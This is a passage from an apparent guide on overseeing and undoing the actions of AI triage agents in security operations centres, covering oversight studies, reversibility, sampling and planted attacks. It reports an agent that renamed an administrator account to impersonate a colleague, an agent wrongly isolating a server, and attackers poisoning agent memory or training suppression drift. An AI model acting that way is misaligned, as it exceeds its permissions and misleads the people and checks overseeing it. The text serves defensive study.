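Explanations might help analysts notice a wrong verdict, but the evidence from security work is limited. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts, with four styles of explanation.

| Explanation shown with the verdict | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% |
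| Short written reason | 71% |
| Counterfactual: what change would have altered the verdict | 78% |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not test the verdict without an explanation, so the study cannot show that explaining is better than not explaining. Participants took around 20 seconds per alert, far less than a real investigation needs. Less experienced participants sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, which is worrying because a model's stated reasons may leave out what determined its verdict.

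Results from live use are mixed. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which analysts made little use of a deployed explanation tool and were no more accurate with it. Analysts ran only three tickets through Banstola and colleagues' assistant in the first four weeks, partly because they did not trust its text summaries of searches. After the researchers added automatic screenshots of the original pages, the analysts used it on 105 tickets in about two months.

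A screenshot lets an analyst check a claim without repeating the search. But the study measured use rather than accuracy, and a screenshot cannot show a source the agent never opened. In the migration case, all the screenshots would have been genuine, but none would have shown the change calendar.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. He argues that they assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for an error to the person who was supposed to catch it.

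The argument applies easily to a SOC. An analyst who approves the mistaken isolation is easy to blame, even if managers assigned two people 20 hours of checks a day and never connected the change calendar. Green would instead require the organisation to justify its use of the algorithm and show, before adopting it, that the proposed oversight works.

However, people with enough time and information do catch errors. Green himself discusses child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. He also considers "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before relying on the machine, for example by having them decide before seeing its advice. The control group in Bono's trial shows how much analysts can catch without seeing the agent's verdict. The university analysts used local knowledge to correct overcautious verdicts.

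These examples justify selective, well-staffed review, but not a policy that only requires somebody to click "approve". Workload is part of Green's complaint, and Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A SOC can answer him only with results, such as the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch during normal shifts. Without such results, it should not count an approval step as protection when deciding how much power to give an agent.

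### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Some attacks spread faster than people can respond. In the invented record of the migration case, 4,312 files on the server changed in 90 seconds. At that rate, ransomware would have encrypted almost 29,000 more files during a ten-minute wait for approval.

Whether to wait depends on the probability that the attack is real and on the cost of each error. Let A be the extra damage that a real attack would do during the wait, and O the cost of a needless outage over the same period. If the analyst will decide correctly at the end of the wait, acting at once is cheaper on average when the probability of an attack is above

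O / (O + A).

Suppose ten minutes of needless outage would cost €10,000 and ten more minutes of ransomware would cost €90,000. Immediate isolation is then cheaper than waiting only if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 10%. In the earlier example of a 99% accurate triage system, only about 9% of flagged alerts were real, so waiting would be slightly cheaper. For an employee's laptop, the outage might cost €100 and the spread of the attack €10,000, so the threshold would be about 1% and immediate isolation would be the better choice.

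*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula to decide when an analyst should escalate an alert. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. In the paper's simulation, acting only on confidence scores of at least 70% led to many more missed attacks. No people took part, so the study shows the effect of a bad threshold but not how often analysts use one. The formula also requires a true probability, which may be much lower than an agent's score of 0.93.

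A SOC can therefore authorize emergency actions in advance. Kang and colleagues would let an agent isolate a production machine that is normally off limits if it has a high-severity sign of ransomware and recent confirmation that its own systems are trustworthy. After the mistaken isolation, they would also require two independent signs of ransomware and limit the agent to giving advice whenever information about planned changes is missing. The last rule would have prevented the mistake, but it would also let an attacker turn off automatic isolation by cutting the connection to the change calendar.

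The SOC also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that the agent should pause. Pausing is right when the proposed action is deleting a database, but it leaves ransomware running when the action is meant to contain an attack. One compromise is to isolate the machine immediately for 15 minutes and reconnect it unless an analyst extends the isolation. That limits the harm of a mistaken isolation during an unattended night shift, but if the attack was real, the machine comes back online with the intruder still on it.

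## Which actions can be undone, and how?

Automatically ending a server's isolation after 15 minutes does not undo all of its effects. The server comes back online, but the customers have lost their sessions, the migration has stopped halfway, and the agent's notes still describe the server as infected.

Undoing an agent's mistake can involve three separate repairs. People may have to restore the agent's memory, which holds the instructions, search results and conclusions it works from. They may also have to restore the systems it changed, such as a server or a service account, and offset effects that have already reached others, such as a notice that a customer has read.

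*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in a simulated software company that needed three kinds of repair. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would remove the false conclusion that it had asked Alex. Somebody would still have to change the account's name back and tell the puzzled colleague to ignore the message.

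*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains why the repairs differ. Software can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point because that memory is data, but only some changes to the outside world have an inverse. Actions that only read, such as a log search, need no undoing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a new file undoes its creation. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no practical remedy. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better tool can move an action into a different class, but a better model cannot. Railway made such a change to its tool when it added a delay to deletions.

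### Common security actions and their inverses

Most containment actions have an obvious inverse, but it works only if somebody saved the right information beforehand, and it rarely undoes all the harm the action caused. Products differ in the details, but the general pattern is as follows.

| Action | Inverse | What to save beforehand | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Lift the isolation | Its network settings and any earlier restrictions | The outage and any interrupted transactions |
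| Disable an account | Enable it again | Whether it was already disabled, and its permissions | Lost working time and failed scheduled jobs |
| Quarantine mail | Release it to the mailbox | The message, its recipients and its folder | Late delivery, perhaps after a deadline |
| Block an address | Remove the block | The existing firewall rules | Lost visits and orders, which may go unnoticed |
| End a process | Start it again | Its start command, its account and a copy of its memory | Unsaved work and possibly damaged data |
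| Delete a file | Restore a copy | The file, its location and its permissions | Failures in the meantime, or permanent loss if there is no copy |
| Revoke credentials | Issue new ones | A list of the people and programs that use them | New logins everywhere, and failures in any program missing from the list |
| Notify a customer | Send a correction | The text, the recipients and the time | The customer may already have acted on the notice |

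Undoing an action correctly depends on knowing the earlier state. Suppose the personnel department disabled an employee's account on Friday because she had left the company, and an agent disables it again on Saturday. If the agent's undo function simply enables the account, it restores the former employee's access. If the agent had recorded that the account was already disabled, the undo function could leave it that way.

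Some of the saved information is also evidence. Ending a process erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of a malicious program that never wrote itself to disk. Copying the memory first delays the shutdown by a few seconds but lets an analyst determine later whether the process was harmless.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on how quickly somebody notices the mistake. If a SOC wrongly quarantines an email and releases it after five minutes, it has done almost no harm, but after five days the email may be an invitation to a meeting that has already taken place.

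### Sagas and compensating actions

Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A database normally treats a group of related changes as a single transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. This works well for changes that take milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours locks the data it uses and makes anyone else who needs that data wait.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, so others can use the data. The designer also writes a compensating transaction for each step. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If T is a step, C is its compensation, and the saga stops after step j, the complete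 history is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

A compensating transaction cannot undo every effect of the original one, because other people may have seen the intermediate results and acted on them. If a travel agency books the last seat on a flight and cancels an hour later, the seat is free again, but a customer who saw a full flight in the meantime may have bought a worse ticket elsewhere.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent might move a suspicious file into a quarantine folder and then lock the folder. Somebody has to unlock the folder before moving the file back.

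The agent's response in the migration case has the form of a saga with three steps: isolate the server, end 41 sessions, and freeze the service account. Reconnecting the server and unfreezing the account almost exactly reverse the first and third steps. Ending the sessions can't be reversed, so the compensation is to let users log in again and to repair any orders they had left unfinished. A compensating action can fail, such as when the directory that manages accounts is down, so the plan should name a person who will finish the job by hand.

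### Recovering from the mistaken isolation

The SOC can choose an order of reversal that limits the damage if its new diagnosis is also wrong, because unfreezing the account and reconnecting the server do not depend on each other. Reversing the agent's three actions in strict order would put the account first and the server last. The sequence below assumes that the customer portal does not use the frozen account.

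| Step | Check before continuing | Reason for doing it at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt the agent's work on the case and copy its records | The agent has no commands waiting | It might otherwise isolate the server again |
| 2. Confirm the migration with its owner and the change calendar | The server, account, time and new file names match the plan, and sample files open normally | If the alert was right, every later step helps the attacker |
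| 3. Pause the migration job | The files have stopped changing | The job could restart on half-renamed files once it regains its account |
| 4. Exempt this account, on this server, for this night, from the ransomware rule | Mass renaming by another test account still raises an alert | The resumed migration would set off the same response |
| 5. Reconnect the server, with the account still frozen | The network log shows traffic and a test order goes through the portal | Customers regain the service while the suspected account stays powerless |
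| 6. Unfreeze the account | Its permissions match the saved list | The migration needs it, but the customers did not |
| 7. Finish or reverse the migration | The files match the inventory from before the migration | This needs both the server and the account |
| 8. Repair unfinished orders and correct any false notices | The 41 users can log in and no order is half complete | Staff now know what failed and for how long |

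A short notice that the portal is down should go out before step 8, but a full explanation should wait for that step. The file checks in steps 2 and 3 can usually be run on an isolated server, because most endpoint tools keep their own connection to it. An administrator should still have another way in, since past major outages often damaged the channel needed for the repair.

In the invented case record, the server was offline for 35 minutes before anybody reported the mistake, and the repair took 15 minutes. Even an instant undo would have shortened the outage by less than a third.

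Doing things in the wrong order can make a recoverable loss permanent. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which an agent cleans up a code repository after a security incident. The agent has to remove leaked passwords from the repository's history and recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. That work survives only as old versions that no branch refers to any more, and removing the passwords means discarding such versions. If the agent removes the passwords first, the work can't be recovered.

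The agent's memory also needs repair before it resumes work on the case. Zhai and colleagues recommend going back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new information. In the migration case, the agent would return to just before the isolation and keep the results of its earlier searches. They tested the rule in 1,008 runs in which a user changed the instructions midway through a task such as planning a trip. It achieved about the same quality as starting again and wasted roughly one-fifteenth as many completed steps. All the tools were simulated, so the tests didn't include the obstacles that compensating actions can meet in practice, such as an airline refusing a refund.

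### Three ways to prepare recovery steps

STRATUS, AgentRewind and POLAR prepare an agent's recovery automatically. They differ mainly in whether they record steps as the agent acts or work them out in advance.

STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. STRATUS carries out repairs in limited batches, saves a checkpoint for each, and records its actions on a stack. After each batch, it compares a measure of the fault's severity with the earlier value. If the fault has become more severe, an "undo agent" works back through the stack, undoing the most recent action first.

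This rule suits cloud repairs, where success means that the service works better than before, but it would be harder to use for containment. In the migration case, isolating the server made the portal fail, so a severity measure based on failing services would have triggered the undo within minutes. It would also reconnect a server with real ransomware, because correctly isolating that server would break the portal too. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, the evidence for this and similar practices in agent software comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

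AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's memory and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the memory and files together and adds the summary. It takes earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again, so it does not repeat their effects.

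Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways from the same point. AgentRewind rescued 30% of the runs, while an agent that simply carried on rescued 8%.

One variant restored the agent's memory but left its files as they were. It succeeded in only 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for agents that never returned to an earlier state, probably because the restored memory described files that had since changed. A SOC could create the same mismatch if it resets a confused agent without first repairing the systems the agent changed.

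In another task, an agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but a wrong setting overwrote them with valid ones. Without AgentRewind, the agent later made replacements that behaved like the originals but had different contents, and failed the task. AgentRewind restored the originals. Microsoft's script for replacing the shortcuts Defender had deleted had a similar weakness because it rebuilt them from a list of programs.

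These results transfer poorly to containment for two reasons. First, the test software reported which requirement the agent had failed after each attempt, and a SOC has no equivalent feedback. Second, AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder. It cannot undo network requests or calls to other services, which an agent uses to isolate computers and disable accounts.

POLAR works out the recovery steps before the agent acts. For each tool, a person writes rules that state what undoes it, under which conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR uses these rules and the current data to build a sequence of inverse steps, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the rule writer's confidence in it. A compensating action scores

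w × (1 − loss),

and an irreversible action or an effect outside the system scores 0. The lowest score becomes the score for the whole sequence, and POLAR refuses the action if it is below 0.80.

If somebody had written such rules for the migration case, reconnecting the server and unfreezing the account might each have scored 0.95. With a loss of 0.2 for the interrupted sessions, the compensation as a whole would have scored 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and POLAR would have blocked the response. That would have prevented the mistake, but POLAR would also block the same response to real ransomware, because the score measures how well people could undo an action, not whether the alert is real.

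Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company. POLAR raised the average score for completed tasks in eight of the 18 combinations. It helped the weaker models with airline bookings, raising the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.35 to 0.46. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and the score of Qwen3.5-27B on the retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

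Kang, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that task scores do not show how much harm POLAR prevented. They also write that an inverse sequence is "not proof that recovery will succeed". In the tests, POLAR only refused actions, so the results give no evidence about whether its recovery steps would have worked.

### Reversal scripts for a SOC

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes automatic recovery for a security operations center. For every action it recommends, the agent would write a reversal script and attach it to the incident ticket, where an analyst could run it with one click. Before acting, the system would also try the action on a simplified copy of the network. The trial should reveal, for example, that isolating a computer would cut off the only DNS server.

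A trial run might well have predicted that the customer portal would fail in the migration case. It could not have shown that the alert was false, and an analyst who expected ransomware might have accepted the outage. The reversal script would have shortened the 15-minute repair. But a script written at 02:14 may overwrite unrelated changes that somebody has since made to the server's network settings, so it should first check that the agent's change is still the latest.

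Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe these safeguards, including reversal scripts and trial runs, in the present tense, but the paper contains no test of them. The evaluation measured how fast the system loads login data, how soon it raises an alert, how accurately it detects intruders in a public dataset, and how long it takes to produce a recommendation. The median time to produce a recommendation was 6.3 seconds, which runs until the explanation appears on the analyst's screen and excludes the analyst's decision and any action. The trained model could choose only among four kinds of search and a final verdict, so it had no containment action to reverse.

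The classification of actions also needs work. *SENTINEL-RL* treats cutting off a live session as reversible and disconnecting a computer as irreversible. Disconnecting a computer may do more damage, but it is much easier to reverse exactly, since nobody can restore an ended session. One part of the design lets the agent quarantine a mailbox without human approval, while another requires approval for every configuration change. A SOC would have to settle such conflicts before using reversibility to decide what an agent may do alone.

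### What researchers have measured

Research on recovery is scarce even outside security. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback.

The 27 works cover different kinds of repair. Some correct a stored fact, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some try to undo an effect on the outside world, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest kind. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much information it lost, and what it cost. AgentRewind's test on 50 failed runs provides this kind of measurement, but only for files. The survey does not include every relevant work, and when a second person classified a sample, agreement on which stages the works covered was only moderate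 (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact count could therefore change, but differences in classification could not explain the gap between 269 and 27.

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs to see how often restoring an agent's own memory would have helped, and traced each failure to its earliest cause. Restoring the memory to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information shared with other agents.

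Detection was the larger problem. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. A checkpoint cannot detect errors, so somebody has to decide when to use it. That is presumably why the study counts checkpoints as a control that would have both detected and reached the error in just one run.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with it. In runs where earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time, though the two were looking for slightly different things. Two of the six systems supplied 88 of the 95 runs. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed test environments, and none involved security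 work. No run affected outside systems, so the study cannot show how often people could have repaired such effects. Nobody restored the agents and reran them, so the figure of 35 is a judgement about what would have happened.

### Why a retry can repeat an action

A lost reply can make an agent repeat an action. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 kinds of fault, gives an example in which a payment service charges a customer but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent sees only that the request timed out, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

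Conventional software uses an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request, to keep a retry from repeating an action. A service that receives the same label twice performs the action only once. Wang and colleagues point out that this can fail with a language model because the model rewrites the request each time. If the software computes the label from the request's contents, slightly different wording produces a different label, and the service treats the retry as a new request.

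Many security actions, such as disabling an account, are safe to repeat because the second attempt changes nothing. Replacing a password is an exception. Suppose an agent replaces the password of a service account, passes the new one to six programs and loses the confirmation. When it tries again, it creates another password, and all six programs, which still have the previous one, stop working.

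Retrying an action can also make it harder to undo. The agent saves the server's state as "connected" and isolates the server, but the reply confirming this is lost. The agent then tries again, first overwriting the saved state with "isolated". An analyst who later clicks "restore previous state" will leave the server offline. To prevent both problems, the software around the model should create the label from the case number, the action and the target, never overwrite the first saved state, and check whether the last attempt worked before trying again.

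### Why a restored agent may repeat its mistake

If a SOC returned the agent in the migration case to its state at 02:14, it would have the same alert and searches, and still no change calendar. With no new information, it would very probably isolate the server again. Such information made a large difference in AgentRewind, where the success rate dropped from 87.8% to 51.2% without the summary of the failed attempt.

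Keeping everything the agent learned would cause a different error, because some of it is no longer true after a restore. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates knowledge that remains valid from claims about a state that no longer exists. In the migration case, the agent should keep the fact that the calendar lists a migration and discard the note that APP-07 is offline. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks, none of which involved security operations.

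Yu and colleagues also warn against drawing too broad a lesson from one failure. An agent that kept the note "mass renaming on APP-07 is a migration" might close the next alert about that server, even if the cause was real ransomware. The note should name the account and the hours of the approved work and should expire when the work ends.

### When undoing a containment readmits an attacker

Undoing any action in a security operations center is also a security decision. Lifting a machine's isolation reconnects any malicious program on it, and re-enabling an account restores access for anyone who knows the password. If the original containment was right, undoing it quickly lets the attacker continue.

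Analysts will be strongly tempted to undo correct containment as well as mistaken containment, because users complain about both. In the earlier example of a 99% accurate triage system, the system flagged about 110 alerts a day as attacks, and about 10 of them were real. If the system isolated a computer for each flagged alert and analysts released every computer whose owner complained, they would probably release most of the 10 computers under attack, since losing an infected laptop is as annoying as losing a clean one. If analysts instead checked each case and recognised nine out of ten real attacks, they would still let about one attacker a day back in.

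The person asking for the release may be the attacker. Someone who has stolen an employee's password can call the help desk and complain that the account is locked. The analyst should therefore confirm the story through a channel that can't be reached from the account, such as a call to the employee's manager. If doubt remains, the analyst can require a new password before restoring the account, which takes the employee a few minutes. For a computer, analysts can first reconnect it to a restricted part of the network and watch it there.

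Restoring an older copy of a system carries a similar risk. A copy from after the break-in contains the intruder's program, while one from before it may still have the weakness that let the intruder in. Restoring the agent itself from a checkpoint can also be dangerous. Ding and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues on attacks in which this brings back a permission that should have ended. If an analyst cancels an agent's access token at 02:30 and someone then restores the agent from a 02:10 checkpoint, the old token returns too. It is harmless only if the service that issued it has its own record that the token is no longer valid.

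## How are wrongly dismissed alerts found and corrected?

Hardly anyone complains about wrongly dismissed alerts, so the SOC has to look for them. Many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months, so it has to do this before the evidence is gone. Reopening a case takes seconds, but it doesn't recover the time the attacker has gained.

Suppose the agent in the migration case kept the careless note "mass renaming on APP-07 is a migration". Five weeks later, an intruder tests ransomware on a few hundred files in an old archive on that server. The agent closes the alert because of the note, and no customer notices. If the SOC discovers the error the next day, it may only have to clean one server. If it takes two months, the intruder may have copied the customer database and created new accounts, and the logs of the break-in may be gone.

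### Checking a random sample of closures

The most direct method is to have analysts re-examine closures chosen at random. If q is the share of closures that are wrong, the chance that n checks find no error is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

A SOC that examines 300 of 10,000 closures and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% are wrong. If 1% were wrong, 300 checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A 1% error rate would still mean about 100 missed attacks. The upper bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of closures checked, so a bound of 0.1%, or ten missed attacks, needs about 3,000 checks. The exact number is nearer 2,600 because the sample is a large part of the 10,000. At three minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours and 3,000 take 150.

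The bound on the error rate depends mostly on the number of checks, not on the percentage of closures checked. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) says that analysts at the security vendor Intezer review a random 5% of all the alerts its system processes. For 10,000 alerts, that is 500 checks, which gives a bound of 0.6% if none finds an error. A SOC with 100 alerts a day would check only five, and a day with no errors found would rule out only error rates above about 45%. It would need 60 days to collect 300 checks.

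The calculation assumes that cases are selected at random. Analysts who pick their own cases will probably prefer short ones. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes a tool at the security company InfoGuard that selects cases at random every week so that nobody can influence the choice.

Choosing whole groups of alerts to save time also weakens the result. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that animals from one herd resemble each other, so testing ten of them yields less information than testing ten from different herds. The number of checks has to rise by a factor of

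D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number examined per group and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike the members of a group are. If a SOC picks 30 detection rules at random and examines ten closures from each, with ρ at 0.2, D is 2.8. The 300 checks are then worth about 107, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong closure they see. If they catch 83%, like the analysts in Bono's trial who did not see the agent's verdict, 300 clean checks count as 249 and the bound is 1.2%. If they catch only 54%, like those who did see it, the bound rises to about 1.9%, which is another reason to hide the verdict from reviewers.

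Some SOCs borrow their sampling rules from manufacturing. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes daily checks at Expel, which monitors its customers' systems. Expel used ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods, to check 20 of about 500 alerts a day. A day passed if the sample had no more than four defects. Even if 10% of all alerts had a defect, a day would pass about 96% of the time. That may be acceptable for lapses in procedure but would be a very poor test for missed attacks. Bortoluzzi's company uses the same standard with separate limits, so that a missed serious incident counts for far more than a procedural lapse, and it checks more cases when batches fail. Bortoluzzi does not report how many errors the checks find.

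### When attacks are rare

A more basic weakness of random sampling is that it can miss wrongly closed alerts when real ones are rare. In the earlier example, only 10 of 10,000 alerts were real. A system that closed all ten would be useless, but only 0.1% of its closures would be wrong, so 300 random checks would miss all ten about 74% of the time.

Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that approved an "elusion test", in which people review a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that checking only those documents can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. A SOC should compare its estimate of missed attacks with the number it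 caught. If it caught 50 attacks and its clean sample allows for 100 missed ones, its system may have caught only a third of them all.

Checking risky closures more often improves the odds of finding errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 closures concern production servers and administrator accounts, and 20 of these are wrong, compared with 10 of the other 9,000. A simple random sample of 300 would contain 0.9 errors on average. A sample of 200 from the risky group and 100 from the rest would contain about four on average.

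Sampling the risky group more heavily weakens the guarantee for everything else. Even if 100 checks among the other 9,000 closures find no errors, as many as about 270 attacks could still have been missed. When the SOC estimates the total number of errors, it must also weight the results, counting each error found in the risky group as five and each one found elsewhere as 90.

Choosing the risky group by severity alone would be a mistake. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* argues that SOCs ignore low-severity alerts by design, although detection tools assign severity without seeing the wider context. Intezer sells a product that investigates such alerts, but the objection seems right, because an attacker who triggers only alerts that nobody samples could go unnoticed.

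The agent's own searches are a better clue to which alerts it wrongly dismissed. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, about a fifth of all closures by the five common agent designs were based entirely on searches that returned nothing. These closures included 211 of the 602 missed attacks, so checking them first would have uncovered 35% of the misses.

### Planted attacks

In a planted test, the SOC runs a harmless imitation of an attack without warning its analysts or its agent. Because the SOC knows the right answer, it can estimate the share of attacks missed from far fewer cases than it would need if it reviewed closed alerts at random. Sixty randomly chosen closed alerts would probably contain no attacks. If the system closes 3 of 60 planted attacks, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 14%.

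The tester can carry out the technique on a real computer, which tests the whole chain from detection to verdict. Inserting a copied alert into the queue is easier but tests only triage. It also requires matching entries in the SIEM, or the agent's searches will return nothing and distort the result.

Planted attacks test only the techniques the testers thought of, and real intruders may use others. An agent might also learn to recognise test computers by names such as TEST-04. The SOC should keep the test out of the agent's memory afterwards, or the agent may learn to treat this kind of activity as harmless. Somebody on duty needs to know about the test so that it doesn't lead to a production server being taken offline.

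Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's completed investigations. A new model or prompt can still change the system's behaviour after that period, so it makes sense to repeat the planted attacks after every change.

### A second system

A SOC can also run another triage system on the closed alerts and have analysts examine those where the two systems' decisions differ. PwC says that teams usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and it offers an AI agent that reviews every one.

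The results of Tsegai and colleagues suggest how much reviewing disagreements between designs might help. The best of the five common designs missed 91 attack alerts, but 65 of those were escalated by at least one of the other four. Analysts who reviewed every disagreement would have had at most 208 closures to check, nearly a third of them attacks.

All five designs missed the remaining 26. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed only about nine alerts in common. Some overlap is unsurprising because the designs shared a model and a set of search tools. A second system from another vendor may also miss the same alerts if it reads the same incomplete logs.

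Asking the same agent to reconsider its verdicts can introduce more errors than it corrects. One design that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors, while another corrected 25 and introduced 132. Even the separate challenge in the researchers' improved design recovered no missed attacks in the main test. All 31 proposed verdicts it reversed were false alarms. The design caught more attacks because its investigating agent gathered better evidence before the challenge began.

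### Searching old data again

Security researchers regularly publish indicators of an attack, such as the internet addresses, file fingerprints or domain names that the attackers used. A SOC can search its old logs for each new indicator and reopen any closed alert that involves a match. It can also run new detection rules over old data. These searches are often the only way to find an attack that looked harmless given what was known at the time.

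A match needs checking, because an address that belonged to an attacker in March may belong to a legitimate business in June. A search can also miss an attacker. If the SOC keeps logs for 30 days and learns of an indicator 75 days after a break-in, the search will find no trace of the break-in because those logs are gone. The SOC should record the period and systems that each search covered, so that nobody later mistakes an empty result for proof of safety. A search also can't find activity that a program never logged. Bugal recommends testing whether systems still produce useful logs under heavy load and during malicious activity.

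### Correcting the fault behind the error

When an analyst discovers that the alert about APP-07 was wrongly closed, the SOC should first reopen the case and assume that an intrusion on the server is still under way. It should suspend the deletion of related logs at the same time, because evidence may disappear while people discuss the cause. The discovery may also start a legal deadline for reporting the incident.

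The SOC then has to find the other decisions with the same fault. It can use the version fields in the decision records to find every closure made by the same model, prompt or rule. Closures influenced by a stored note are harder to trace unless the records also list which notes the agent read. If they do, the SOC can find every closure that relied on the note about migrations, perhaps 180 of them, and check them all in nine hours.

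A faulty prompt can affect far more cases. If it was in use for 40 days and the agent closed 500 alerts a day, the SOC has 20,000 closures to re-examine. At three minutes each, four analysts working eight hours a day would need about 31 days. If the SOC keeps logs for 60 days, the oldest evidence will start to disappear 20 days into the review. Extending the retention period would preserve the evidence, but an intruder may still be active, so analysts should start with important machines, powerful accounts and cases that resemble the known error.

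A corrected version of the agent can shorten the work by re-examining all 20,000 closures. Analysts would then check the ones it escalates and a random sample of the rest. Before relying on the corrected agent, the SOC should test it many times on the alert that exposed the fault, because its verdict can vary. An agent that escalates the alert in 20 out of 20 runs might still close it up to 14% of the time.

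The note also needs correcting, or the agent will repeat the mistake. Fatouros and colleagues propose adding an analyst's correction to the agent's memory only after a further human review, because an attacker who can insert false lessons can control later decisions. They have not tested this safeguard in a working SOC.

Attackers may not need direct access to the memory. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, finds no formal, auditable method for feeding case outcomes back into detection rules that avoids two dangers. One is "suppression drift", in which the system learns to ignore more and more alerts. The other is a blind spot that an attacker controls. For example, an intruder could set off 50 harmless alerts of one kind, wait for the system to learn to close them, and then attack in a way that raises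 the same kind of alert. A SOC can limit both dangers by giving every learned exception an expiry date and continuing to sample the alerts it suppresses.

### Measured error rates

Published miss rates for LLM triage range from zero to more than two-thirds. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts from two public network traffic datasets. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested their own agent on attacks they replayed in cloud accounts.

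| Study | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Source of the correct answers | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, main test | 225 | 1,022 | Annotated events from a recorded attack | 40.4% to 70.2% for five common designs; 3.1% for the improved one |
| Tsegai and colleagues, second recording | 20 | 317 | Annotated events from a recorded attack | 1 of 20 for the improved design |
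| Begimher and colleagues | 475 | 319 | Replayed activity, labelled by one engineer and checked by another | 2.9% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, first set | 50 | 50 | Labels in the TII-SRC-23 dataset | 0 of 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet; 7 of 50 for GPT-4o-mini |
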